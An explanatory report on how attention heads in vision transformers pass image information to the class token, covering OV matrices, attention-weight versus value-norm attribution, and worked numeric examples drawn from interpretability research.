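# How attention heads combine value vectors and pass image information to the class token in vision transformers

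## Patches, the class token and the layers of a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that treats an image as a sequence of small squares. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard version, which applies the transformer, an architecture from machine translation, to pieces of pictures instead of words. The network turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers) called a token, and revises these tokens layer by layer. An additional token, the class token, goes through the layers with them, and the network's answer ("heron", say) depends only on the class token's final state. Since the class token starts out the same for every image, any information it holds about a particular picture must have come from the squares. Attention heads, of which each layer has a dozen or so, carry this information to the class token.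 A head computes a vector from every token and takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and the layer adds the result to the token being updated.

Because a sum can be split into its terms, researchers have tried to trace a given prediction back to particular heads and parts of the image. The value of their answers depends on details of the computation, which are easiest to see by following one image through the network.

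### From pixels to 197 tokens

With a patch size of 16, the network cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch contains 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers in total. A learned matrix, the same one for every patch, maps these numbers to a vector of length $d$. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models in the original paper, $d$ also happens to be 768; the larger two use 1024 and 1280. At this point each vector depends only on its own patch.

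The later layers treat their input as an unordered collection, so the network needs another way to record where each patch sat. It adds a position embedding to each patch's vector. This is a second learned vector that depends only on the patch's place in the grid. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left these embeddings out, accuracy fell from about 64 to 61 per cent. They measured this by fitting a simple classifier to the network's output, using five labelled images per class from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They call the gap large, but it is perhaps more striking that the network still reaches 61 per cent without knowing how the patches were arranged. Embeddings that explicitly encode row and column did no better than plain ones. The plain ones had already picked up the grid's layout during training, so neighbouring patches ended up with similar position embeddings.

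Finally, the network puts the class token at the front of the sequence, which then has 197 vectors. The class token has the same length as the other vectors and its own position embedding. Its starting values are learned during training and are the same for every image.

In this report, $z_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$. Token $i=0$ is the class token, and tokens $i=1,\dots,N$ are the patches, with $N=196$ here. The layers run from $l=0$, the input, to $l=L$, and $h$ numbers the heads within a layer from 1 to $H$. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) also puts the token index in the subscript and the layer index in the superscript, while the original vision transformer paper does the reverse.

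The name "patch token" is slightly misleading for the vectors with $i \geq 1$. The vector $z_{57}^0$ describes square 57, but one layer later, $z_{57}^1$ may already contain information that attention has mixed in from anywhere in the image. It keeps the number 57 only because it occupies that position in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads already attend to most of the image in the lowest layers.

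### A token from language models

The class token comes from language models. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described a language model that begins every input with an artificial symbol, [CLS]. To classify a sentence, they multiplied the final vector at that position by a new matrix with one row per label, and trained the whole network a little further on the task. They warned that before this further training, the vector does not meaningfully represent the sentence. So the position gets its role from the training objective rather than from any special component.

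Dosovitskiy and colleagues adopted the class token to stay as close as possible to the text transformer. They had no other strong reason to use it, and averaging the final patch tokens worked about as well once they had adjusted the learning rate. The design has lasted nonetheless. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin et al. (2026) still describe the class token as the place where global information collects, and its final state as the source of the prediction.

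### What one layer does

The 197 vectors now pass through $L$ blocks of identical construction, 12 of them in ViT-Base. Each block makes two additions to every token:

$$\hat z_i^{\,l} = z_i^{\,l-1} + \left[\mathrm{MSA}^l\!\left(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1})\right)\right]_i$$

$$z_i^{\,l} = \hat z_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l\!\left(\mathrm{LN}(\hat z_i^{\,l})\right)$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, which runs the layer's $H$ heads in parallel. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small two-layer network with a non-linear function between its layers. LN is layer normalisation, and $Z^{l-1}$ is the set of all 197 vectors.

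Attention takes in every token at once, while the MLP updates each token separately. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) presents a method for restricting the flow of information between patches during training. The method has to act only on attention, because information has no other way to move between patches. The class token starts as the same constant for every image, and an MLP can only rework what the token already holds. If the class token couldn't attend to the patches in any layer, the network would therefore give the same output for every image.

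Layer normalisation looks like housekeeping, but it complicates the algebra later on. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed it to steady and speed up training. Given a vector $x$, the operation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

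The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vector (1, 3, 5, 7) has mean 4 and standard deviation 2.24. Before gain and bias, both it and (10, 30, 50, 70) become (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). A head therefore receives the pattern of a token's entries without their overall size. The operation computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each token, so it moves no information between tokens.

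The class token and patch tokens go through the same layers, including normalisation with the same gain and bias. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) nonetheless reports that the normalisation before attention brings the similarity between the two kinds of token close to zero. Trained networks evidently learn to separate the class token from the patches at this step.

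The original transformer applied normalisation after each addition, as $\mathrm{LN}(f(x)+x)$, where $f$ is either attention or the MLP. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))+x$, with one extra normalisation after the last layer, as the current standard, since the older order made training unstable. Vision transformers have used the newer order from the start. Each token's running vector therefore changes only by addition until the final normalisation, whereas in the older order every layer rescales what earlier layers added.

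### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls that running vector the residual stream, and each token has its own. The paper studies language models, but the algebra is the same for images, and the 2026 papers on information flow and on backdoors both use the same description. In this description, the stream does no processing. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying the stream's current state by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and some MLP neurons do this.

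For the class token, one can write the whole history on one line:

$$z_0^L = z_0^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l$$

Here $a^l$ is the vector that the attention of layer $l$ adds to the class token, and $m^l$ is the vector that the layer's MLP adds. In ViT-Base the sum has 25 terms, one for the starting vector and two for each of the 12 layers. The starting vector is the same for every image, so only the other 24 terms can differ between images.

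### From the class token to an answer

In an ordinary classifier the last step is short. The network applies the final layer normalisation to $z_0^L$ and compares the result $y$ with one learned vector $w_k$ for each class $k$:

$$s_k = \langle w_k, y\rangle + b_k$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and $b_k$ is a learned constant. The class with the highest score $s_k$ is the prediction. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a slightly larger head, with one hidden layer, for the first phase of training and replaced it with this linear one when they adapted the network to a new task.) The head doesn't use the final states of the 196 patch tokens, so the last block's changes to them don't affect the prediction, because the class token has already received its last weighted sum.

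Much of the research on attribution concerns a model that reads its answers off in another way. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. One network encodes images, and in several versions it is a vision transformer of the kind described above, with an additional layer normalisation before the first block. The other encodes text. A learned matrix $P$ projects the final class token into a space that the two networks share, so that the representation of an image $I$ is $M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,\mathrm{LN}(z_0^L)$. The closeness of the image to a text $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their two vectors:

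$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert \, \lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

Each training batch contained 32,768 image-text pairs. Training raised each image's similarity to its own text and lowered its similarity to the other texts in the batch.

A model of this sort can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without any labelled examples from the task. One puts the name of each class into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the resulting sentences, and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2 per cent on ImageNet this way, up from the previous zero-shot figure of 11.5 per cent. That matched the original ResNet-50, an older type of image network trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs. These figures are now out of date, but *Generative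 Models* (2026) still describes the procedure in the same terms.

The two ways of reading the class token are similar. Radford and colleagues point out that zero-shot CLIP is also a linear classifier, with weights that the text encoder generates from the class names. The text vectors replace the $w_k$, and dividing by the length of the image vector scales all class scores equally, so their order does not change. In practice, though, the classifier now also depends on the wording of the template. ImageNet has classes for both the construction crane and the bird, and the word "crane" alone is ambiguous. The default template alone improved accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5. How much a part of an image contributes to "crane" therefore depends on the sentence used to represent that class.

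### Attributing a prediction

Attributing a prediction means dividing its score among parts of the network or the image so that the shares add up to the score. An electricity bill can be divided this way among appliances because the meter adds up what they draw. Most functions do not add up separate contributions from their inputs, so a method that attributes their output to those inputs has to supply its own rule for the division.

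The final state of the class token is a sum of vectors, and the score for a class is the dot product of its class vector with that sum. This equals the sum of the separate dot products, so the score can be divided among the vectors without choosing a rule for dividing it. Suppose that vectors have two entries, the network has one layer and the class vector is (2, 1). The class token starts as (1, 0), attention adds (3, 1) and the MLP adds (−1, 2), which makes (3, 3) and a score of 9. The starting vector contributes 2, attention 7 and the MLP 0. The MLP contributes nothing to this score, even though it changes the class token, because the vector it adds is perpendicular to the class vector. Its contribution to another class's score could be different.

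Elhage and colleagues note that a purely additive stream is unusual. Even residual networks such as ResNet-50, the closest relatives in wide use, apply non-linear functions to the running vector, and a non-linear function of a sum generally can't be split into a sum over the terms.

Vision transformers differ from the toy example in two ways. One is the final layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the terms together. This is only a minor problem, because the standard deviation is a known number for a given image, and Gandelsman and colleagues divide every term by it.

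A more fundamental problem is that the terms depend on each other, because layer 9 computes what it adds from a stream that already contains the output of layers 1 to 8. Layer 3's share of the sum counts only its direct effect, which is what it added to the class token itself. It leaves out the indirect effect, which is how layer 3 changed the prediction by altering the inputs of later layers. A layer can therefore have a share of zero and still be indispensable, if it prepares the patch tokens from which later heads draw. Conversely, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* that removing an important head may greatly change the output of its own layer and yet hardly change the final probabilities. They attribute this to heads in later layers compensating for the loss.

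## How a head turns attention weights and value vectors into its output

The vector $a^l$ that the attention of layer $l$ adds to the class token is a sum to which each of the layer's heads contributes one vector, built from all 197 tokens. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) gives the full computation that updates a single token, including the learned constants that many descriptions leave out. For a prediction, the relevant case is one head updating the class token. The head starts from the normalised tokens, $x_i = \mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1})$.

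### From scores to weights

The head multiplies the class token by a learned matrix to form a query. It multiplies every token, including the class token, by another learned matrix to form a key:

$$q = W_Q x_0 + b_Q, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i + b_K$$

Every head of every layer has its own matrices and biases, so strictly each symbol should also have the indices $l$ and $h$. Queries and keys are much shorter than tokens. Their length $d_k$ is usually $d/H$, the token length divided by the number of heads, which is 768/12 = 64 in ViT-Base.

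The attention score of token $i$ is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by the square root of $d_k$:

$$g_i = \frac{\langle q, k_i\rangle}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps scores in a similar range regardless of head size. A dot product of two vectors with 64 entries adds up 64 products. If the entries were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the total would have a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ would bring that back to 1.

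A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{N} e^{g_j}}$$

Suppose an image has only three patches, A, B and C, and the scores are 0 for the class token, 1.79 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. The exponentials of these scores are about 1, 6, 2 and 1, which add up to 10. Dividing each by 10 gives weights of about 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

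The attention weights depend only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to all four scores would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which would cancel. The key bias $b_K$ therefore has no effect, because it adds the same amount, $\langle q, b_K\rangle/\sqrt{d_k}$, to every token's score. Exponentials are never zero, so every token keeps some weight, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) notes. The weights add up to 1 even when no patch holds anything useful for the class token.

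In the first layer, the class token and its query are the same for every image, so its attention weights differ between images only because the keys differ. From the second layer on, the query can also depend on the image.

### From value vectors to the head's output

The head multiplies each token by a third matrix to form its value vector. It takes the weighted sum $r$ of the value vectors and multiplies this by an output matrix:

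$$v_i = W_V x_i + b_V, \qquad r = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad o = W_O\, r$$

In ViT-Base, the value vectors and $r$ each have 64 entries. The output matrix has 768 rows and 64 columns, so $o$ has 768 entries, the same number as a token, and the layer can add it to the class token's residual stream.

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. One can therefore move $W_O$ inside the sum and merge it with $W_V$:

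$$o = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i\, W_{OV}\, x_i \;+\; W_O b_V, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this rearrangement to study language models, and Gandelsman and colleagues applied it to the class token of CLIP. $W_{OV}$ is the OV matrix. The vector $W_{OV}x_i$ is what token $i$ would write into the class token if it received all the weight, leaving the bias aside. Multiplied by the attention weight it actually receives, this becomes the token's weighted value term. (Gandelsman and colleagues write $W_{VO}$ for the same matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues, like Jeanneret and colleagues, treat tokens as rows and put the matrices on the right, which changes the look of the formula but not its content.)

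Suppose the head in the example has no biases and its OV matrix turns the four tokens into the vectors in the fourth column.

| Token | Attention score | Weight | OV-transformed token | Weighted value term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 0.1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Patch A | 1.79 | 0.6 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.06, 0.06) |
| Patch B | 0.69 | 0.2 | (3, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| Patch C | 0 | 0.1 | (−1, 2) | (−0.1, 0.2) |
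| Sum | | 1 | | (0.56, 0.46) |

The head adds (0.56, 0.46) to the class token. Patch A has three times the weight of patch B, but B's weighted value vector is much longer, so attention weights alone are a poor measure of how much a token contributes to the head's output.

If the query were twice as long, all the scores would double. The exponentials would become 1, 36, 4 and 1, A's weight would rise to 0.86, and the output would shrink to about (0.35, 0.23). As the scores grow further, the output approaches the value vector of the highest-scoring token, here (0.1, 0.1). In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this limit for attention heads in general and show that the output's distance from that vector falls exponentially with the gap between the highest score and the others.

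The bias can be written outside the sum because the attention weights, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, add up to 1, so the weighted copies of $b_V$ add up to exactly one $b_V$. The value bias therefore adds the same vector, $W_O b_V$, to the output whatever the image or the weights. Kobayashi and colleagues instead include the bias in each token's transformed vector, which changes the terms but not their total. If $W_O b_V$ were (1, 0), the head's output would be (1.56, 0.46) either way, but including the bias in the terms would change A's term from (0.06, 0.06) to (0.66, 0.06). Nearly all of A's apparent contribution would then be a share of a constant that the head adds for every image, including images that contain nothing like A.

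Attention mixes the patch tokens from the first layer on, so in a later layer the term for patch B corresponds to B's position, but not necessarily to what square B shows. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore call the output a weighted sum of local data only where the tokens are still local.

### Adding the heads

The heads in a layer are easier to separate than the usual description suggests. In the original transformer, the layer stacks the results $r^1, \dots, r^H$ of its heads into one long vector and multiplies this by one large output matrix. This can seem to blend the heads, because the matrix acts on the whole stack.

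Elhage and colleagues show that it doesn't, by cutting the large matrix into blocks of columns, one per head:

$$\left[W_O^1,\, W_O^2,\, \dots,\, W_O^H\right] \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r^h$$

Each block of the output matrix multiplies only its own head's result. For example, if two heads produce the numbers 2 and 3, and the columns of the output matrix are (1, 0) and (4, 5), then multiplying the stacked vector (2, 3) by the matrix gives (14, 15). Multiplying each head's number by its own column gives (2, 0) and (12, 15), which add up to the same vector. Programmers prefer the stacked version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

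Putting the two sums together gives the layer's whole addition to the class token:

$$a^l = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{OV}^{l,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1}) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The constant collects the value biases of all heads and one further bias that the layer adds after the output matrix. In ViT-Base the double sum has 12 × 197 = 2364 terms. Adding up the terms of one head gives that head's output, and adding up the terms of one token over all heads gives everything that the token wrote into the class token in this layer. Jeanneret and colleagues arrive at the same double sum. (Their printed formula leaves the head index off the attention weights, although each head computes its own.)

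### Where to read and what to write

A head's four matrices work in pairs. Queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens the head attends to. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes from a token and what it adds to the class token as a result. Elhage and colleagues treat the two pairs as separate circuits, QK and OV. If we ignore biases, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can be merged into a single matrix, just as $W_V$ and $W_O$ can, because $\langle q, k_i\rangle = x_0^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_i$.

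The merged matrices are used only for analysis. Elhage and colleagues write that a network that multiplied by them would be "horribly inefficient". For ViT-Base, $W_{OV}$ has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ together have about 98,000.

The class token's current state affects a patch's term only through the attention weight, which is a single number. The vector $W_{OV}x_i$ depends on the patch token alone. For example, a striped patch contributes the same vector through a given head, scaled by the weight, whether the class token has gathered signs of a zebra or of a deckchair. A different vector would have to come from another head or from a later MLP that transforms the sum.

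Elhage and colleagues found signs of this restriction in small language models with a single attention layer. Suppose that one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases the head reads from "keep" and writes the same vector, so it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". The researchers call such errors bugs, though they suspect that the model still predicts better overall with this head than without it.

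Since training fixes the OV matrix, one can also study what a head would write without running the model. Elhage and colleagues did this for 12 heads of a one-layer language model. They combined each OV matrix with the matrices that turn words into vectors and vectors back into word scores, then looked for signs that attending to a word raises that word's score. By their measure, which uses the eigenvalues of the combined matrix, 10 of the 12 heads copied words to a significant degree. They regard this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some words it should copy.

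The QK side makes attention more flexible than the convolution in older image networks such as ResNet-50, because the positions a head reads from can depend on the image's content. A convolution also applies matrices to neighbouring positions and adds up the results, but its design fixes which positions it combines. Elhage and colleagues note that a set of heads could reproduce any convolution if each always attended to one fixed offset, such as the patch immediately to the left.

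### Holding the weights fixed

The matrices are separate, but they share inputs. A patch token supplies both the key that affects its attention weight and the value that the weight multiplies, so changing the patch will usually alter both.

Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining that the model runs twice. They record all the attention weights during the first run, then use them in place of the weights the model computes during the second. With these "frozen" weights, the head's output is linear in the normalised tokens, apart from the constant. Doubling one token's OV-transformed vector doubles that token's term and leaves the other terms unchanged.

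The example shows how much the output can differ between frozen and ordinary attention. Suppose patch B changes so that its OV-transformed vector doubles, from (3, 1) to (6, 2), and its score also doubles, from 0.69 to 1.39. With frozen weights, the output moves from (0.56, 0.46) to (1.16, 0.66). With ordinary attention, the exponential of B's score rises from 2 to 4 and the sum of the exponentials from 10 to 12, so B's weight rises to 0.33, A's falls to 0.5, and the output is about (1.97, 0.88). A's term shrinks from (0.06, 0.06) to (0.05, 0.05), although A itself has not changed.

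The weighted value vectors sum exactly to the head's output for the image that produced the weights. Predicting the output if a patch were different also requires the attention scores.

With its attention weights frozen, a head's output is linear in the normalised tokens. Fel and colleagues note that it is linear in the residual stream only if one also freezes each token's mean and standard deviation. In the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues, freezing the attention weights makes the final scores a linear function of the input tokens, if normalisation is ignored. This does not hold for a whole vision transformer, because its MLPs are nonlinear.

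### What a head can write

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the vector $r$ is a weighted average of the value vectors. It therefore lies within their convex hull, the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between two of its points. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* describes this as interpolation without extrapolation. Multiplying by the output matrix preserves weighted averages, so without biases $o$ lies within the convex hull of the OV-transformed tokens. In the example, that hull is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and A's vector lies inside it. No choice of weights could make the head write a first entry above 3 or a second entry above 2. It also couldn't write (3, 2), which is within those limits but outside the triangle.

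A real head may not be able to produce every point in the convex hull of its value vectors. Fel and colleagues prove that it can if queries can produce every possible pattern of scores. A head in ViT-Base doesn't meet this condition, because a query with 64 entries cannot set 197 scores independently. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the head might still reach the whole hull. The hull is therefore best understood as an outer limit on the head's output.

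*Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) treats the limit as a defect and conjectures that it makes the network harder to adjust during training. The paper reports that removing the limit made results less sensitive to training settings, which supports the conjecture only indirectly. A full layer has more freedom than one head because it adds one point from each head's hull. If a second head could write anything between (0, 0) and (2, 0), the two together could reach (5, 1), which is outside the triangle. *Settling* (2026) warns against extending the hull property from a single head to a whole transformer, whose non-linear layers can move the result outside the hull.

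Building on this geometry, Fel and colleagues propose that the tokens of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, are sums of mixtures of a few typical examples. A token might, for instance, add a rabbit from a set of animals to brown from a set of colours. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. They also prove that the set of all outputs a layer can produce does not, in general, determine the separate sets that its heads contribute, just as a rectangle is the sum of many different collections of line segments. Splitting a layer's output into heads therefore requires the network's matrices and attention weights.

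A head's small dimension also limits what it can read and write. Since $W_O$ has only 64 columns in ViT-Base, everything a head writes, for any token in any image, lies in one subspace of at most 64 dimensions out of 768. $W_V$ reduces 768 numbers to 64, so a patch token can change in at least 704 independent directions without affecting its value vector in that head. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the value vector a bottleneck, and observe that a second head sometimes has the same attention pattern, which lets more information through. Heads can also avoid interfering with one another by writing into separate subspaces. The 12 heads of a ViT-Base layer have 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions between them, just enough to cover the residual stream without overlap, though the architecture doesn't force them to divide it that way.

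## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large contribution

Pictures of an attention head usually colour each patch by its attention weight. In the four-token example, the picture would highlight patch A, which received 0.6 of the weight but contributed almost nothing to the output.

Besides the weight itself, one could measure a token's share by the length of its weighted value term, or by the projection of that term on a class direction. With $u_i = W_{OV}x_i$ for the OV-transformed token, the three measures are

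$$\alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i\lVert u_i\rVert, \qquad \alpha_i\langle w, u_i\rangle$$

The class direction $w$ is the vector the network uses to compute a class score. To explain why the network prefers one class to another, we take $w$ to be the difference between their two vectors. Suppose in the example the first entry counts towards "dog" and the second towards "cat". The direction for dog against cat is then (1, −1), and the projection is the first entry minus the second.

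| Token | Weight | Length of weighted value term | Dog minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A | 0.6 | 0.085 | 0 |
| Patch B | 0.2 | 0.63 | +0.4 |
| Patch C | 0.1 | 0.22 | −0.3 |

The projections add up to 0.1, which is exactly the head's contribution to the margin between dog and cat. The lengths add up to 0.94, but the output is only 0.72 long, so the lengths are not shares of it. However, a projection depends on the classes chosen. Patch A scores 0 because it contributes equally to dog and cat, but it would score 0.06 for dog alone. Like every term in the sum for the final class token, a projection also measures only the direct effect.

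### Lengths in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-based analysis, which measures contributions by vector length. They ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages, averaging 122 tokens, and recorded the weight and the length of the transformed vector for every pair of tokens in every head. On average, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head was 22 per cent of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

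Most of this variation comes from the heads' matrices. The tokens' own lengths vary by only about 12 per cent, but in each head that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, the matrices stretch vectors at least 1.8 times as much in some directions as in others. A vision transformer normalises each token just before it enters the head, so the matrices probably account for most of the variation there too.

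A spread of 22 per cent would seldom overturn a ranking by weight, since weights can differ by a factor of a hundred. The errors become serious where weight and length are related. The rank correlation between them was −0.69 for [SEP] (the symbol that marks the end of a passage), −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. BERT gives [SEP] a great deal of weight, and earlier researchers had been puzzled to find that changing this weight hardly affected the model's predictions. The short vectors offer an explanation, because a very short vector contributes little even when its weight is large. For ordinary words, length hardly offsets weight in this way.

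The figure for [CLS] may not apply to images, because it describes what all the tokens of a text receive from [CLS], while an image classifier depends on what the class token receives from the patches.

In BERT, common words such as "the" have shorter transformed vectors than rare ones (the correlation between length and frequency rank is 0.75), but the attention weights show almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT apparently reduces the contribution of common words through their value vectors rather than their weights. Kobayashi and colleagues also compared both measures with hand-matched word pairs in a German-to-English translation model. When they paired each English word with the German word of greatest weight, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8 per cent. Pairing by the length of the weighted term reduced it to 25.0 per cent. GIZA++, a program built to match words between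 languages, had an error rate of 21.0 per cent.

### Direction and cancellation

Vector length shows that patches B and C contribute different amounts, but not that their contributions have opposite effects on the choice between dog and cat. C cancels three quarters of what B adds. In the extreme case, if two patches wrote (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal weight, the output would be zero, but norm-based analysis would still show two large contributions.

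A term's length also depends on whether it includes the value bias, as it does in norm-based analysis. Adding the bias from the earlier variation on the example would increase the length of A's term from 0.085 to 0.66 but B's only from 0.63 to 0.82, making the two look almost equally important.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the measure by projecting each term on the head's output:

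$$c_i = \frac{\langle o, \alpha_i u_i\rangle}{\lVert o\rVert^2} = \alpha_i \cdot \frac{\lVert u_i\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert} \cdot \cos(o, u_i)$$

These contribution weights add up to 1, and a token that opposes the output gets a negative weight. In the example, the weights are 0.12 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.07 for C. C's weight is positive even though C pushes the decision towards cat, because the weights measure agreement with the head's whole output, and much of that output may be irrelevant to the two classes.

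To test the measure, Cunningham and Cirone ranked the tokens in four language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, set the transformed vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and observed how much worse the models predicted text. If a ranking is good, the predictions should get much worse. Ranking by attention weight did worst. Multiplying the weight by the length of the transformed vector helped, and also accounting for the vector's direction gave the largest improvement. The experiment left out tokens that resemble the first token of the text, a special case in these models.

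Their regressions on Llama-3.1-8B suggest why direction matters so much. For tokens other than the first, the attention weight alone explains 45 per cent of the variance in contribution weights, weight times length explains 58 per cent, and weight times cosine explains 83 per cent. Contribution weights are by definition the product of attention weight, length and cosine, so these figures show only which factors vary most. When the first token is included, the order reverses, with weight times length explaining 49 per cent and weight times cosine 31 per cent. Cunningham and Cirone expect the measure to carry over to vision transformers, but they did not try it on any.

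### Lengths and values in vision transformers

The pattern from BERT also occurs in vision transformers, at least among the most heavily attended tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared the value vectors of such tokens in DINOv2-G, a very large version of DINOv2, with those of other tokens. The heavily attended tokens would all appear as bright spots in an attention map, but in one group, mostly in early and middle layers, the value vectors had less than a fifth of the usual length. In another group, mostly in deeper layers, they had the usual length.

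A large attention weight also does not always reflect what the patch shows. In the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, *Bifocal* (2026) finds that the class token gives more weight to patch tokens with long vectors, whatever the patches contain. Normalisation removes the differences in length, but long tokens share a direction that remains afterwards.

Does length then rank patches better than weight? Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, compared the two on a vision transformer that chooses driving actions, such as slowing down, from a camera image. They hid up to a fifth of each image, starting with the patches that a measure ranked highest, and added up the model's accuracy over the steps. A lower total means that the measure found patches the model needed. They used 1,000 test images and three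 ways of hiding a patch:

| What the researchers replaced | Ranking by weight | Ranking by weight and value length |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with the image's average colour | 673.0 | 661.2 |
| Patch vectors, with zeros | 681.0 | 658.4 |
| Attention weights, with zeros | 711.1 | 652.8 |

Accounting for length improves the results in every case, including on a second score based on log-odds. The gain is small, though, at under 2 per cent when Zhu and colleagues hide pixels and about 8 per cent when they set attention weights to zero. They studied only one model and give no error ranges, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

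A token can also receive little attention and still contribute to the output. *Focus Matters* (Kim, Yoon and Kong, 2026) examines the quarter of tokens that receive the least attention in the image encoders of several vision-language models. In the middle layers, attention concentrates on a few tokens and these tokens' share of the weight drops sharply, but their contribution to the output, measured with the value vectors included, stays noticeable.

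In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues then replaced the value vectors of these tokens with the image's average value vector. The proportion of captions that mention an object not in the picture fell from 45.0 to 30.8 per cent, while a score for overall caption accuracy barely changed (74.2 to 74.1). Making the low-attention contributions five times as large raised this proportion and reduced the accuracy score to 34.7. When they instead replaced a random quarter of the values, the proportion still fell to 39.6 per cent, so more than a third of the improvement does not depend on choosing low-attention tokens. The captions come from a language model that reads patch tokens, so this is evidence about the encoder's values in general and only indirectly about the class token.

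The weight still matters. In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to name objects in photographs by averaging the patch vectors inside each object's labelled box and comparing the average with the text vectors of the category names. They named 8.4 per cent of the objects correctly with the value vectors from the last layer of a CLIP ViT-B/16, and 43.1 per cent with the weighted value terms for the class token from the same layer. The comparison uses the cosine, which stays the same if all the vectors are multiplied by one number, so the weights can help only by changing how much each head and each patch counts in the mixture. A value vector apparently contains useful information about an object mainly in the heads that attend to that object.

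### What happens when a token is removed

All three measures describe a sum that the head has already computed. Because of softmax, they don't reliably predict what would happen without the token.

If we delete patch A and apply softmax to the remaining tokens, the exponentials for the class token, B and C are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4. Their weights become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the output changes from (0.56, 0.46) to (1.25, 1.0). The margin for dog over cat rises from 0.1 to 0.25, although A contributed 0 to the margin. The margin rises because A's weight of 0.6 had reduced the terms of B and C to two fifths of their size without A.

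For any token $i$, with no value bias, the change on deletion is

$$o_{-i} - o = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(o - u_i)$$

The effect of removing a token therefore depends on how far its transformed vector lies from the output, not on the length of its term. Removing patch A has a large effect because its transformed vector is close to zero, the output is not, and A holds much of the attention weight.

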